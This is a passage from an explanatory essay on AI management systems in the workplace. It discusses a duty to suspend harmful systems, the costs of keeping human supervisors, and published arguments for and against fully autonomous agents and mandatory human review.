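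They also propose a duty to suspend harmful systems. The Platform Work Directive already contains a version for platforms, but a general duty would need a clear trigger, because an employer in the middle of a project can always find a reason to wait. For example, an independent reviewer could examine 40 randomly chosen decisions a month from a system with a promised error rate of 5%, and suspend it if six or more are wrong. If the system kept to that rate, this would happen by chance in about one month in 70. If the error rate rose to 15%, it would happen in more than half of all months, so the system would usually be suspended within three months.

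Suspension is possible only if people can take over the work. A company that has dismissed all its schedulers can't turn off its scheduling software on a Friday night without leaving Saturday's shifts empty. Employers could reduce the disruption by suspending only the system's authority, so that it goes back to advising supervisors, but they would still need enough supervisors who know the job. Keeping those supervisors is probably the largest hidden cost of a credible duty to suspend, since saving on managers is a main reason to buy the system.

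### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Hugging Face, oppose building fully autonomous agents. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, they argue that the risks to people grow as people give agents more control. They cite a case from 1980, when American warning computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. People discovered the error by comparing the report with other warning systems. Mitchell and colleagues think that agents can deliver most of their benefits while people keep the ability to intervene.

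Applied to management, this argument requires only that the human can sometimes notice a mistake that the software cannot, and can act before the harm becomes permanent. She does not have to be wiser than the software. For example, Luna would have issued a first warning to someone who had already had several if a person had not corrected it.

But Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code, beyond limits set by people. An agent that assigns tasks and files warnings through a fixed set of tools is one step below that, so their conclusion doesn't directly rule it out. Because they link risk to how much control people give up, their reasoning supports tighter limits on more serious decisions at least as well as it supports a single ban. The missile example also depends on independent evidence, since the people who stopped the alarm could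 check other instruments. Many workplace reviewers have only the system's own log.

### The case for leaving managers out

The writer Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like*, expects AI-run companies to have advantages that human-run ones can't match. A company could make as many copies of its best manager as it wanted, and a central AI could follow far more of the company's work than any human chief executive. If he is right, the human reviewer might be the least informed party involved. Staff might also benefit, since an agent that had read every message on the hospital project could tell that late records had delayed the tester, while her supervisor might not.

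People who take this view can also argue that compulsory review keeps human error and bias in decisions. Managers made poor exceptions to the hiring test, and the Italian and German professionals brought preferences for men or women to their choices. Review also takes time, so approval could come too late for a worker who needs the next day off.

The objection about delay is easier to answer, because an employer can let software grant requests immediately and send only refusals to a person. This works for a day off but not for a promotion, where choosing one worker means refusing another.

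The objection about bias and error is harder to answer. In the earlier example of a month with 1,000 adverse decisions, a hurried reviewer corrected 15 wrong decisions but cancelled about 48 right ones. Someone who counts every error equally would remove her from the process. But she does more good than harm if leaving a wrong decision in place is more than about three times as bad as cancelling a right one. That is debatable for a written warning over lateness, but many people would put the ratio far above three for a dismissal.
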